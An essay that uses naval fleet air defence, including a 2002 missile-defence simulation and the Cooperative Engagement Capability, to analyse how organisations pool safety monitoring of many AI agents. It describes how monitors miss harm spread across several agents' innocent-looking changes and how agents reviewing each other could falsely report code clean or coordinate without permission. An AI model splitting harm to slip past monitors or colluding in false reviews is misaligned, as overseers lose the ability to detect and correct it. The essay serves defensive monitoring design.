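# Fleet-wide and ship-by-ship defence, and what they imply for pooled safety monitoring of AI agents

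## Defending a fleet and monitoring a group of AI agents

Fleet air defence is the protection of a group of warships against aircraft and missiles. Each ship can defend itself, or the ships can share radar data and divide the targets among them. Navies found that ships acting separately tend to fire at the same targets and leave others untouched, and that sharing radar data lets them intercept more. Organisations that run many AI agents now face a similar choice. An AI agent is an AI model that plans and acts through tools over many steps, and a monitor is a program, model or person that checks an agent's behaviour for harm. Monitoring can be separate, where each monitor assesses its own agent using only what it observes itself, or pooled, where monitors share evidence, scores or verdicts and decisions use information from all the monitors.

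Whether the naval lesson holds for AI agents is an open question, and the analogy still needs testing. Writers on agents have made related comparisons with neighbouring fields, though these are not earlier versions of the naval one. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) compares agent monitoring with cybersecurity. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points to international aviation, where two national air traffic control systems handle one flight under common rules.

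### How ships defend themselves

*Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) divides the work of a warship's defences into detect, control and engage. Radars produce measurements, and the ship's computers combine those that belong to the same object into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and type, and whether it is friend or foe. The crew and the software then decide whether to fire, with which weapon and when.

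*Battle Group Operations* (Phillips, 1981) goes through the steps for stopping a missile launched from 100 nautical miles away at three times the speed of sound. The missile arrives in about three minutes. In that time, the defenders have to establish a track, identify it as a target, judge the threat, decide whether to fire and from which ship, pass on the order, find the target with a fire-control radar, compute a trajectory, launch an interceptor, guide it, check whether it worked, and launch another if it did not. A large attack can require several dozen of these sequences at once.

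One of those steps, deciding which ship should fire, is needed only because there is more than one ship. The weapons of a battle group overlap in reach, so a target may be within range of several ships. Phillips calls it unacceptable for several systems to fire at the same target, because it wastes ammunition and leaves the group able to engage fewer attackers. Farris and Hunt pointed out the same year, in *Battle Group Air Defense Analysis*, that while some targets draw too many shots (over-engagement), others may draw none (unengaged threats).

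In their worked example, sixty attackers approach a group of ships, and each one that gets through has a 50% chance of damaging a ship. For the group to have an 80% chance of escaping all damage, the defence must destroy each attacker with a probability above 99%. With interceptors that hit half the time, that takes seven shots per attacker, or 420 in all, if the ships get only one chance to fire. If they can fire, see which attackers survived, and fire again only at those, the average falls by 40%, to 4.2 shots per attacker, or about 250 in all.

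Farris and Hunt also give a formula for the number of targets a group can handle:

*N* = *R* × *T* × *S* / *e*

Here *R* is the number of engagements (salvos fired) one ship can carry out per minute, *T* the time available in minutes, *S* the number of ships, and *e* the average number of times the ships engage each target. The assumed values are ten engagements a minute, one minute of vulnerability, and two missiles per salvo. A salvo destroys its target 75% of the time, so a quarter of the targets need a second salvo and *e* is 1.25. If the attackers all arrive together, one ship can handle eight and five ships can handle 40.

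The figure of 40 holds only if no two ships fire at the same target by accident. If two ships fire at each target, unaware of each other, *e* rises to about 2.1 and the same five ships cover only about 23 targets. The chance of destroying each of those targets on the first attempt rises from 75% to about 94%, but about 37 attackers now meet no fire from these weapons. Better coordination could reduce that number only to 20, because five ships can cover at most 40 targets.

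### Twenty coding agents in one codebase

Reid and colleagues describe an AI agent as a language model inside software that runs it in a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. A multi-agent deployment is several agents working in one system or a shared environment. The agents don't have to message each other, since one can affect another by changing a file they both use. In consultations with industry up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connect agents on purpose, but that agents working for different people encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and codebases.

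Suppose a software company has twenty coding agents, each working for a different engineer and changing the same codebase. The numbers that follow are invented to show the arithmetic. Each agent has a monitor that reads the record of its actions and raises an alert when something looks harmful. A person then investigates the alert. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes roughly this arrangement at frontier AI companies, where AI models review transcripts after the agents have acted and human reviewers judge whatever the models flag.

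Suppose each agent takes 200 actions a day and the monitors wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones, producing about 80 false alarms a day across the group. Two reviewers can each investigate 15 alerts properly, for a total of 30. If a monitor also flags a harmful action that day, its alert is one of 81, and reviewers who pick at random have a 37% chance of reaching it. The other 63% of the time, the harmful action gets through despite being flagged, and is in naval terms a leaker.

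Real figures for this are scarce. According to GovAI, the AI company Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions), but not how often those transcripts survive later filters and reach a person. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts there face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the critical ones. Reid and colleagues expect the same of overloaded reviewers of AI agents, who would start approving actions by reflex. They suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, adding reviewers, slowing the work down or pausing low-priority agents. A company can pause its own agents whenever it likes, but a fleet has to fight to slow an attack. In Farris and Hunt's example, one ship can handle 40 attackers instead of eight if they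 arrive over four minutes, but only aircraft and long-range missiles harassing the enemy can spread the attack out.

### Sharing out the work and sharing the evidence

Accounts of naval coordination often treat two separate gains as one. The first comes from coordinating fire so that each target gets the right number of interceptors; a 2002 Johns Hopkins simulation compared four ways of doing this. The second comes from sharing sensor data so that every ship has better tracks than its own radar could provide. The main example is the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that passes radar data between ships. The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) notes that ships on this network can fire at targets they cannot see, and credits both shared tracking and shared rules for assigning weapons to targets. But ships can do one without the other. They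 could divide the sky into sectors in advance without exchanging radar data, or share a perfect picture and still all fire at the nearest missile.

The coding agents show the same split. Suppose one agent renames a login function, and the monitors of several other agents flag the odd-looking edits that result. With separate queues, several reviewers may investigate the same event. If half of the day's 80 false alarms repeat another alert, merging the repeats leaves 41 cases, and the chance that reviewers reach the harmful one rises from 37% to 73%, even though no monitor has become more accurate. Sorting the queue by severity would help for a similar reason. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) points out that without it, analysts spend as much effort on a trivial anomaly as on a critical failure.

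Suppose that one agent loosens a permission, a second writes a routine that copies customer records into a folder, and a third schedules a nightly upload of that folder. Each change has an ordinary explanation, and each monitor lets it pass. Rearranging the queue of alerts cannot help, because none of the changes raised one. Somebody has to look at all three together. Anthropic described the same problem in 2025 when explaining how it monitors AI models that operate computers. A user who asks the model to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a single click is not enough to tell which. Anthropic therefore summarised individual interactions first and then looked for patterns across the summaries.

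That kind of pooling seems to be rare. Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents can lack safety properties that every member has, and adds that all the monitoring protocols Anderson knows of assess agents one at a time. If that is right, most organisations have yet to get either benefit of pooling.

### What the monitors can share

Monitors can pool raw evidence, scores or verdicts. Raw evidence is the record of an agent's commands, file changes, messages and written reasoning. A score is a monitor's numerical rating of how suspicious that record is. A verdict is the decision that follows, such as "harmless" or "block this". Ships have roughly the same options. As Bath explains, the Cooperative Engagement Capability carries radar measurements as well as tracks, while older data links such as Link 16 carry only tracks, which one ship's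 computers have already worked out. A ship can also share only a conclusion, such as "hostile".

Each step from evidence to verdict loses information. In the case of the copied customer records, all three verdicts are "harmless", so pooling them adds nothing. Pooling scores might work better. Suppose the company starts from a 1 in 1,000 chance that something harmful is going on, and each of the three changes multiplies the odds of harm by four. Any one of them raises the chance to about 0.4%. Together they multiply the odds by 64 and raise the chance to about 6%, perhaps enough to justify a reviewer's time. This only works if the three signals are independent. If the three monitors run on the same model and all reacted to the same harmless quirk, the true factor is closer to four than to 64. The scores also have to mean the same thing, and a 0.3 from one monitor may be equivalent to a 0.6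 from another. Navies have this problem too. Bath notes that each source of track data generally has its own way of stating how accurate it is.

Only the raw evidence shows that the permission, the folder and the upload fit together, but it also takes by far the most resources to share. Srikumar and Nguyen take the case of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool use becomes impractical, and that the data is held by different companies that do not share it. They recommend light checks on everything and heavier analysis for the few cases that get flagged. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% this way. But a light check applied to one action at a time is likely to drop evidence that looks harmless piece by piece, which is the evidence pooled monitoring needs.

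Monitors that share information need a common way to identify what it is about. Bath writes that a shared picture counts as common only if every participant holds the same track number, position and identity for each object. Otherwise two ships may treat one aircraft as two, or two as one. The problem is arguably worse with AI agents, because a company can run many copies of the same agent at once. If four alerts are all labelled "coding agent", nobody can tell whether they concern one event or four. Reid and colleagues call for lasting identifiers that distinguish each running copy, not just the type of agent or its underlying model.

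### Where the comparison is loose

| Fleet air defence | AI monitoring | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Harmful action by an agent | Harm may be spread over many actions that look innocent |
| Interceptor | Hour of a reviewer's time | Review often comes after the action, so it limits damage instead of preventing it |
| Over-engagement | Duplicate review | A second opinion can be worth having when reviewers disagree |
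| Unengaged threat | Alert that nobody investigates | Most alerts are false, so most of the neglected ones do no harm |
| Track number | Identity of an agent or task | Agents can be copied, restarted or split into sub-agents |

The biggest difference, which the table leaves out, is that an AI agent can be something to protect, a source of information and an attacker all at once. In fleet defence these are separate objects, and once the crew has identified them correctly, they don't change roles. The company wants to keep its coding agents working and protect them from tampering. It also relies on their logs, their written reasoning and sometimes their reviews of each other's code to know what is going on. But any of these agents may be the source of the harm.

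Farris and Hunt treat enemy jamming at sea as a serious problem because it shortens the range at which radars detect a missile, which gives the ships fewer chances to fire. A jammer works from outside, whereas a misbehaving agent that reviews another agent's code and wrongly reports it clean puts a false report into the pool through a channel that the company set up and trusts. Several such agents could vouch for one another, which is a practical worry after the incidents of 2026 in which agents coordinated without permission. Anderson advises that a monitor should always be a different model from the agent it watches, ideally from a different family of models. Using a different model is already usual, Anderson says, but using a different family is not.

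## Four ways to share out the shooting: the Johns Hopkins simulation of 2002

In *A Comparison of Tactical Ballistic Missile Defense Engagement Coordination Schemes* (2002), Moskowitz, Gassler and Paulhamus of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory simulated one missile raid under four rules for deciding which ship fires at which missile. They wanted to find out which rules best keep ships from firing at the same missiles.

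In the raid, four US Navy ships defend a set of sites in Northeast Asia against twenty ballistic missiles, which all land within ten seconds of each other. Each ship can engage only five missiles at a time because its radar has to study each incoming cluster of objects closely enough to tell the warhead from the spent booster. The firing policy allows one salvo of two interceptors per missile, and the missiles fall too fast for any ship to check the result and fire again.

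Four ships with five engagements each can just cover twenty missiles, so nearly every over-engagement leaves another missile unengaged. (Occasionally a ship finishes one interception early enough to fit in a sixth engagement.) Geography makes the problem harder, because no missile is within reach of all four ships. Nine missiles are within reach of three ships, seven are within reach of two, and four are within reach of only one.

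Moskowitz and colleagues ran each rule 100 times under ideal conditions, in which radars detected everything early, tracks had no errors and interceptors never failed. They then ran each rule another 100 times under conditions they considered achievable with the equipment of the day, which included missed detections, tracking errors, limited communications and some interceptor failures.

### The four rules under ideal conditions

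Under free fire, the ships do not coordinate. Each ship ranks the missiles it can reach by the importance of the site under threat, then by how soon it would have to launch, and works down from the top. Since all the ships rank in the same way, they tend to pick the same missiles. The ships engaged only two of the six missiles heading for one site, while two ships each engaged four of the five heading for another. Almost every run ended with four or five missiles unengaged.

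With fixed sectors, planners assign each site to one ship in advance, and a ship engages only missiles aimed at its own sites. This needs no communication and, under ideal conditions, never produced an over-engagement. It still did worse than free fire, because the raid didn't match the plan. One ship faced four missiles, another seven, a third nine and the last none. The ship with seven usually missed two and the ship with nine missed four, leaving six threats unengaged while the other two ships together had six engagements to spare.

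Under first launch, the ships plan independently, but a ship that fires broadcasts which track it has engaged, and the others drop any plans to engage it. Shafer, Phillippi and colleagues (2002), in *Distributed Weapons Coordination Conceptual Framework*, a companion article from the same laboratory, also call this "shoot-and-shout" and list the Cooperative Engagement Capability among the systems that used it. First launch beat both free fire and fixed sectors. But two ships that launch at nearly the same moment can't warn each other in time, and ships fire without regard to which ship is needed where. The ship farthest from the interception point has to launch earliest, because its interceptor has the longest flight. A distant ship can therefore use up its five engagements on missiles that others could have taken, leaving none for a missile that only it can reach.

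The distributed engagement decision settles the matter before anyone fires. Each ship works out which missiles it could engage and when, and sends this list to the others. Every ship then runs the same procedure on the same data, so they all arrive at the same assignment without a commander having to issue it. For each missile, the procedure eliminates candidates until one ship is left:

1. It removes shots that leave too little time to coordinate, and ships that are already full or short of ammunition.
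2. It passes over ships that already have more than three engagements under way, if a less busy ship can take the shot.
3. It favours shots that leave time for a second attempt, then ships with clearly more ammunition left.
4. It breaks ties by the shortest interceptor flight and, failing that, by the lowest ship number.

The limit of three in the second step addresses the weakness of first launch by holding back some capacity for missiles that only one ship can reach. If every ship that could fire is already above the limit, the procedure ignores the limit, because an engagement by a heavily loaded ship is better than none. Under ideal conditions, this rule left almost no missile unengaged. Over-engagements happened only three times, each time because one ship had never tracked a booster and so gave the accompanying warhead a second track number.

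### What a bad picture did

Duplicate track numbers became far more common under realistic conditions. The ships' shared picture averaged 1.3 track numbers per tracked object, and it never showed exactly one track for each of the twenty missiles. About 16% of the detections the planners had counted on never happened.

Duplicate track numbers do the most damage to rules that depend on messages. If one ship calls a missile track 12 and another calls it track 15, an announcement that track 12 has been engaged won't stop the second ship from firing at track 15. Moskowitz and colleagues attribute 96% of the over-engagements under first launch, and 88% under the distributed decision, to duplicate numbers. Some of the remaining 12% were not really mistakes, because the simulation also counted an over-engagement when an interceptor failed and another ship took over.

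The opposite error, two missiles under one number, was rarer but arguably worse, since a ship may then hold fire on a missile that no ship has engaged. The distributed decision partly protects against confused labels by grouping missiles that fly within a kilometre of each other and, where one ship can reach them all, assigning that ship the whole group. It then doesn't matter if two ships have swapped the labels of two neighbouring missiles in the group.

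The bad picture barely affected fixed sectors. A ship only had to know roughly where a missile would land, and the tracking errors were too small to move the predicted impact from one ship's sites to another's. Ships had no messages to misread and no track numbers to match, so there were still no over-engagements. Typically, five or six threats went unengaged. Free fire hardly changed either. In some runs it did slightly better, with three unengaged threats, probably because a ship that failed to detect a high-priority missile engaged one it would otherwise have ignored.

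This robustness is a weak argument for fixed sectors, which never provided the benefit that a bad picture takes away and still left the most threats unengaged of the four rules. The distributed decision still came first, but its lead over first launch became much less clear. Only one of the 400 realistic runs, under the distributed decision, ended without a leaker, partly because interceptors fail. If every missile drew one salvo and each salvo worked 90% of the time, all twenty missiles would be stopped in only about 12% of runs.

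The simulation covers a single raid, sized to match the ships' capacity exactly, and a single type of ship. The laboratory was also testing its own idea. Shafer and colleagues write that it developed a distributed decision method between 1997 and 1999 and specified it for the Cooperative Engagement Capability, but that the Navy then removed that network from the missile-defence programme concerned, so nobody implemented the design. Duplicate engagements still draw complaints. *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* (2026), a Defense.info commentary on the war with Iran, attributes part of the coalition's rate of interceptor use to them.

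### Choosing at random, and choosing alike

A simpler case shows how much duplication to expect without any coordination. Suppose all four ships can reach all twenty missiles, and each picks five at random. A given missile escapes one ship's choice with probability 15/20, and escapes all four with that probability to the fourth power. The expected number of untouched missiles is

20 × (1 − 5/20)^4 ≈ 6.3

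The salvos that should have gone to those six missiles go to others that already have one.

Ships can do much worse than choosing at random. If the four ships rank the missiles identically and each takes the top five, they all fire at the same five and leave the other fifteen untouched. The ships in the simulation ranked by the same criteria, but they did better than this because they couldn't all reach the same missiles.

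### Twenty alerts and four review teams

In AI monitoring, the ships could represent four review teams and the missiles twenty alerts about AI agents, with each team having time for five proper investigations. Each naval rule then corresponds to a familiar way of handing out work.

| Naval rule | Way of assigning alerts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free fire | Every team sees all the alerts and takes the ones that look most serious | Teams investigate the same alerts |
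| Fixed sectors | Each team handles alerts from its own set of agents | One team is swamped while another is idle |
| First launch | A team marks an alert as taken when it starts work | Specialists fill up with alerts that anyone could have handled |
| Distributed decision | Teams post what they can handle and how busy they are, and one rule assigns everything | Duplicate or mislabelled alerts spoil the assignment |

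The developers of Linux faced something close to free fire in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code, finding the same bugs and reporting them separately to a private mailing list, where they could not see what others had already sent. The project's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, says that several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. The researchers were like ships with the same ranking, and the maintainers had to work through the duplicates.

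AI agents can duplicate each other's work in the same way. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes sixteen copies of Anthropic's model Claude writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. These agents were writing code rather than monitoring it, but they also had to divide up the work. Before starting a task, an agent wrote a file naming it into a shared folder, and any other agent that tried to claim the same task had to choose another. This is first launch, with each agent announcing its task as it starts work. It went well while there were many separate failing tests to fix.

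The agents then moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, a single enormous task. All sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had an existing, trusted compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that each agent worked on bugs in a different set of remaining files. This is closer to fixed sectors, with the boundaries drawn at random. Lecture slides from UT Austin use the case to show that a broad role such as "fix the compiler" does not divide the work.

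Sorting a company's alerts by severity helps a single team, but it can lead separate teams to pick the same ones. If four teams each pick five of 200 alerts at random, they will cover about 19 different alerts out of a possible 20. If they each take the top five from the same sorted list, they will cover five.

A company can avoid this more easily than a fleet, by using one queue that assigns each alert to one team. Navies have reasons to avoid a central dispatcher. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a central command node as a single point of failure and a communication bottleneck. A company's review teams rarely lose contact, and they have hours to coordinate where ships have seconds. The distributed version of the rule is more relevant to people in separate organisations who have no common dispatcher, such as the researchers reporting Linux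 bugs.

But a single queue doesn't get rid of duplicate alerts. Suppose there were twenty events and the monitors reported six of them twice, giving 26 alerts, or 1.3 per event as in the simulation. If the queue picks twenty of the 26 at random and sends each to just one team, three or four events still get no review. Grouping would help here as it does at sea. If all alerts about the same files or the same task go to one team, that team can spot two alerts about the same event and close the second in a minute.

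The distributed decision's limit on busy ships also applies to monitoring teams. If only one team can read the payment code, that team should not fill its five slots with alerts that any team could handle. A first-come, first-served queue does not prevent this.

### When a second look is worth having

So far, a second look at the same alert has counted as pure waste. That would be right if the first look always found whatever was there. Suppose instead that an investigation catches a real problem with probability *p*, and that different investigations succeed or fail independently. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all twenty alerts be real and equally serious. Twenty looks spread over twenty alerts catch 20*p* problems on average. Doubled up on ten alerts, they catch

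10 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²) = 20*p* − 10*p*²

The loss from doubling up is therefore 10*p*². If only some of the alerts are real and nobody can tell which, both totals shrink by the same proportion.

*Internetting of Fires* (Olwell and Washburn, 2002), a Naval Postgraduate School study of land combat, gives the corresponding formula for targets chosen at random. With *m* shots and *n* equal targets, the expected number destroyed is *n*(1 − (1 − *p*/*n*)^*m*). Here shooters choose afresh before each shot, so even one shooter can hit the same target twice. The table below applies the formulas to twenty looks and twenty alerts.

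| Chance that a look catches the problem | Caught, one look each | Caught, alerts chosen at random | Caught, two looks at ten alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 18.0 | 12.0 | 9.9 |

Coordination helps most when the reviewers are good. Spreading reviews evenly catches 50% more than assigning them at random when reviewers are excellent, but only about 10% more when they are poor, because a second review of the same item then often finds what the first one missed. Olwell and Washburn similarly conclude that shooters gain little from coordinating when all shooters and targets are alike and the chance of a hit is not too high.

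The gain from coordination was larger in the mixed scenarios, where targets differed in value and shooters differed in which targets they could hit. The best assignment typically destroyed about 20% more value than uncoordinated fire, and two coordinated shots per shooter achieved about as much as four uncoordinated ones. Alerts about AI agents seem closer to this mixed case, because they range from a badly named file to a deleted customer database, and reviewers differ in what they understand.

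Unequal stakes can also justify a second look. An alert's stakes are the chance that it is real multiplied by the harm if it is missed. If each look catches a fraction *p* of real problems, a first look at a minor alert removes a fraction *p* of its stakes. A second look at a major alert removes only *p*(1 − *p*) of the original stakes, because it helps only if the first look failed. The second look is therefore the better use of time if the major alert's stakes are more than 1/(1 − *p*) times the minor alert's. That threshold is two times if reviewers catch half of all problems, five times if they catch 80%, and ten times if they catch 90%.

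The algorithm that Mammadov and colleagues propose for assigning weapons works on this principle. Each unit bids how much its weapon would reduce the expected value of the surviving targets, and the units settle conflicting bids among themselves. The algorithm assigns several weapons to one target only when that achieves more than using them elsewhere. Earlier auction methods of this kind generally valued a target without considering how many weapons were already assigned to it. In simulations, the new algorithm found better assignments than the older methods with less communication.

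### Looking before firing again

Firing again only at the missiles that survive the first shot saved 40% of the interceptors in Farris and Hunt's example. Atkinson and Kress explain this saving in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*. If a defender will fire up to *N* interceptors at a threat, and each works with probability *p*, the chance that the threat gets through is (1 − *p*)^*N*, however the defender divides them into salvos. But the average number used depends on the division. With interceptors that work half the time, a quarter of the threats get through whether the defender fires two together or fires the second only if the first misses, but the first method always uses two interceptors and the second uses 1.5 on average.

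This advantage mostly disappears in the review of alerts. Atkinson and Kress assume that a defender can see whether an interceptor has destroyed its target. But when a reviewer marks an alert "harmless", the company can't see whether the reviewer has missed a problem. Suppose 5% of alerts are real and reviewers catch half of those. If the company gives a second review to every alert in which the first found no problem, it will review 97.5% of alerts twice, which is almost as much work as reviewing them all twice. It needs some other sign that the first review may have failed, such as a reviewer who reports being unsure.

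Verdicts of "harmful" take much less work to check. Suppose one of the twenty alerts is real, and a reviewer catches a real problem 80% of the time but wrongly judges 5% of harmless actions to be harmful. One look at each alert then produces, on average, 0.8 correct findings and 0.95 wrong ones, so rechecking only those findings takes an average of fewer than two extra looks. If the company acts only when both reviewers agree, the wrong findings fall from 0.95 to about 0.05, but the chance of acting on the real problem falls from 80% to 64%. That may be a good trade when acting means shutting down a service that many people depend on, but a bad one when the possible harm is severe and a false alarm would do little damage.

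A few deliberate duplicates also help a company find out how good its reviewers are. Under a perfectly efficient assignment, only one team sees each alert, so the company would never learn from the assignment that a team had started approving alerts without reading them. Sending a small random share of alerts to two teams would reveal this. All of these calculations assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently, and a second look helps less if they tend to miss the same things.

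### Software monitors and human reviewers

Ships and review teams can handle only a fixed number of targets or cases at once. But a company can run another copy of a software monitor for the price of the computing, so two monitors can check the same action without leaving another unchecked. Better assignment therefore saves mainly on human review and other costly investigations, such as rebuilding a damaged system to find out what an agent changed.

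Extra monitors can still lower the chance of catching a harmful action, because they add false alarms to the queue for human review. The monitors at the company in the previous section wrongly flag 2% of harmless actions, or about 80 a day, and its reviewers have time for thirty alerts. Suppose each monitor flags a harmful action half the time and reviewers pick alerts at random. With one monitor per agent, the chance that a harmful action is both flagged and reviewed is about 19%. If the company adds a second monitor with independent errors and sends everything that either one flags to the same queue, the chance that a harmful action is flagged rises from 50% to 75%. But false alarms roughly double, so the chance that it is both flagged and reviewed falls to about 14%.

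If the reviewers instead start with the actions that both monitors flagged, the chance rises to about 34%. Fewer than two harmless actions a day would be flagged by both, so the reviewers could check all of these and still have most of their thirty slots left for the rest.

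## Sharing raw radar data: the Cooperative Engagement Capability

In the Johns Hopkins simulation, duplicate track numbers undid much of the benefit of coordination. Duplicates arise easily when each ship builds tracks from its own radar, then tries to match them with other ships' tracks. With the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), ships instead exchange the radar measurements behind their tracks, and each ship builds its tracks from the combined measurements. The same Johns Hopkins laboratory conceived the system in the early 1970s, first tried a prototype at sea in 1990, and described the design in *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995).

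### From radar echoes to a shared track

The measurements are only relatively raw. Lee, Lundy and Krill (2002), in *History of BGAAWC/FACT*, describe a processor that the Navy added to one type of radar in the 1980s. On each turn of the antenna, it reduced about 20 million samples to 4,000 possible echoes, then 900 contacts, and then 140 track updates. CEC ships share data from near the end of this process. Each measurement gives an object's distance, bearing and elevation, and sometimes how fast it is approaching. A ship sends measurements once it has at least a tentative track of the object, and it doesn't smooth them over time first.

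Ships first need consistent measurements of where they are. In the 1980s, their navigation could be off by a few miles, and their radars were often aligned to different norths. A radar misaligned by one degree puts an aircraft 100 kilometres away about 1.7 kilometres from its true position, so two ships tracking the same aircraft may report it as two aircraft. CEC corrects these errors through a process called gridlock. The computer finds objects that several radars are tracking, compares the reported positions, and calculates the corrections that make them match.

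It then combines the measurements, giving more weight to the more accurate radar. If the errors are independent, the best weight for each measurement is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is its typical error, and the error of the combination is

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If one radar has an error of 100 metres and a second has an error of 50 metres, the second gets four times the weight of the first, and the combined error is about 45 metres. If the first radar puts a missile at a distance of 20,000 metres and the second at 20,100, the combined estimate is 20,080. CEC applies this principle through a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's current position and corrects the prediction with each new measurement.

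An improvement from 50 metres to 45 is small, but radars gain much more from each other when they are inaccurate in different directions. Bath (2002) notes in *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* that a ship's radar can measure distance to within about 6 metres but measures angle far less precisely, so the region where the target might be is thin and wide. When two ships view the target from different directions, their regions cross, and the target must lie in the overlap. This can shrink the uncertainty by a factor of ten or more.

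The weights have to be right, though. Suppose a third radar joins with a true error of 500 metres. Weighted correctly, it improves the combined estimate only slightly. If it reports an error of 50 metres, the formula gives a combined error of 33 metres, but the real error rises to about 220 metres, far worse than either of the first two radars alone. Grant (2002), in *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control*, says CEC still faces two challenges, one of which is admitting lower-quality data without corrupting the shared picture.

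Each ship builds its own picture rather than adopting a finished one from another ship. Because all the ships run the same software on the same measurements, they should produce the same tracks, with the same numbers. Bath, Boswell and colleagues (2005), in *Detection Systems Information Fusion*, call the resulting pictures "nearly identical", with minor differences due to transmission delays and limited bandwidth.

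### Counting each measurement once

Suppose ships exchanged finished estimates instead. Ship A has the 100-metre radar and ship B the 50-metre one. B sends its estimate to A, which combines it with its own and gets an error of 45 metres. A sends this result back, and B combines it with its own 50-metre estimate as if the two were independent. The formula gives an error of 33 metres. But A's result already consisted mostly of B's measurement, so B has counted its own radar twice, and the real error is 46 metres. Another exchange would lower the calculated error again, although neither radar had taken a new measurement.

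Overconfidence in a track's accuracy leads to mistakes about which measurement belongs to which object. A ship's computer adds a new measurement to a track if it falls within the region where the object could plausibly be. If that region is too small, a measurement of the same aircraft can fall outside it and start a second track. If it is too large, the track may pick up measurements of a neighbouring aircraft, and two tracks can swap identities. Bath therefore sees little benefit, for this purpose, in a more accurate track unless the ship also has a reliable estimate of that accuracy.

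Sharing measurements prevents double counting because each one enters the calculation only once. Older data links such as Link 16 prevent it by letting only the ship with the best track report it, which discards what the other ships saw. Bath also describes a compromise in which a ship combines a short run of measurements into one estimate, sends it, and then starts a new estimate from scratch, so that no measurement contributes to two messages.

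Measurements take less data to send than tracks, too. By Bath's count, a measurement takes six numbers, while a track takes 33 if it includes a full account of its errors, which a recipient can't work out without the measurements. Measurements also reveal a turn sooner. Two identical radars that pool their measurements see the target twice as often, which cuts the error caused by a turn to a quarter. Combining two finished tracks doesn't reduce that error, since each track still relies on one radar's slower updates. For objects that can't manoeuvre, such as a spent rocket stage in space, the two methods do about equally well.

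Bath does find that working from separate tracks is better when the ships can't remove their alignment errors and each radar sees the target reliably. Each ship then sorts its own measurements first, and these are at least consistent with each other because they come from one radar.

### Cueing a radar and firing on borrowed data

The shared picture may include a missile that a ship's own radar has not found. If the track meets that ship's criteria for a threat, and the radar has time and energy to spare, the combat system automatically cues the radar, pointing it at the reported position. A radar searching the whole sky needs a strict detection threshold, or random echoes would fill the picture with false tracks. When it looks at a spot where another ship has already found something, it can accept a much weaker echo. According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, studies and tests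 showed cueing greatly extends the range at which a ship can detect a target.

A ship can also fire at a target it has not detected. It steers the missile with another ship's measurements, then uses the same data to aim a radar beam at the target. The missile follows the beam's reflection at the end of its flight. The measurements have to arrive quickly and often enough to replace the ship's own. Each CEC ship therefore carried a dedicated antenna that exchanged data with one other ship at a time, switching between ships many times a second on a schedule kept by atomic clocks.

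### Trials at sea and on a mountain

In 1994, the Navy devoted an entire carrier group to a test for the first time. Five ships carried CEC: the aircraft carrier *Eisenhower*, the cruisers *Anzio* and *Cape St. George*, the destroyer *Kidd* and the amphibious assault ship *Wasp*. In crowded airspace off Virginia, all five built the same picture. They also kept track of aircraft hidden behind heavy jamming, because their radars were in different places.

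In June, the group fired at drones near Puerto Rico, many of them flying just above the sea behind aircraft that jammed the ships' radars. In the first engagement using another ship's data, which was deliberately easy, one cruiser fired at a high-altitude drone using the other cruiser's radar. The testers kept the firing ship from reporting its own measurements so that it had to rely on the other's. In almost all of the harder trials that followed, the missiles came close enough to destroy their targets, according to the laboratory, which had invented the system and ran the tests.

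The Mountain Top trials of January and February 1996 tested a way for a ship to engage low-flying targets beyond its own radar horizon. Because the Earth curves, a radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 10 metres only within about 30 kilometres. The horizon is much farther off from an aircraft, but the radars needed to guide a missile were too heavy to fly. Zinger and Krill recount in *Mountain Top* that the testers instead put them 3,800 feet up a mountain in Hawaii, where the horizon for the same missile is about 150 kilometres away. A cruiser below then engaged low-flying drones beyond its own horizon, while the mountain radar tracked each drone and illuminated it for the cruiser's missile. Pooling let the cruiser engage targets it could not otherwise have engaged at that distance, which is a much larger gain than a more precise track.

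### The ships that could not deploy

CEC's success in trials did not guarantee that it would work with a ship's other systems. Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* (August 1998) reported that software faults had kept two cruisers, *Hue City* and *Vicksburg*, from deploying with a battle group. The Navy had spent $10 million upgrading the ships' computers, but the computers did not work together properly, which limited the ships' ability to launch weapons. Richard Price, a naval analyst at the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's spending watchdog, attributed the trouble to joining old and new systems from different suppliers, each with its own programs and databases.

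The Navy postponed its formal evaluation from 1998 to 2000 so that developers could make repairs, and eventually held it in 2001. It also linked combat systems at sites on land so that engineers could test them together without assembling a fleet. In a four-hour stress test in February 2001, eleven linked units handled 800 to 1,000 tracks at once. The Navy's evaluators then found the shipboard system effective and suitable for use. Grant, who had managed the programme at Johns Hopkins, says it was unusual for such a complex system to receive that verdict without conditions.

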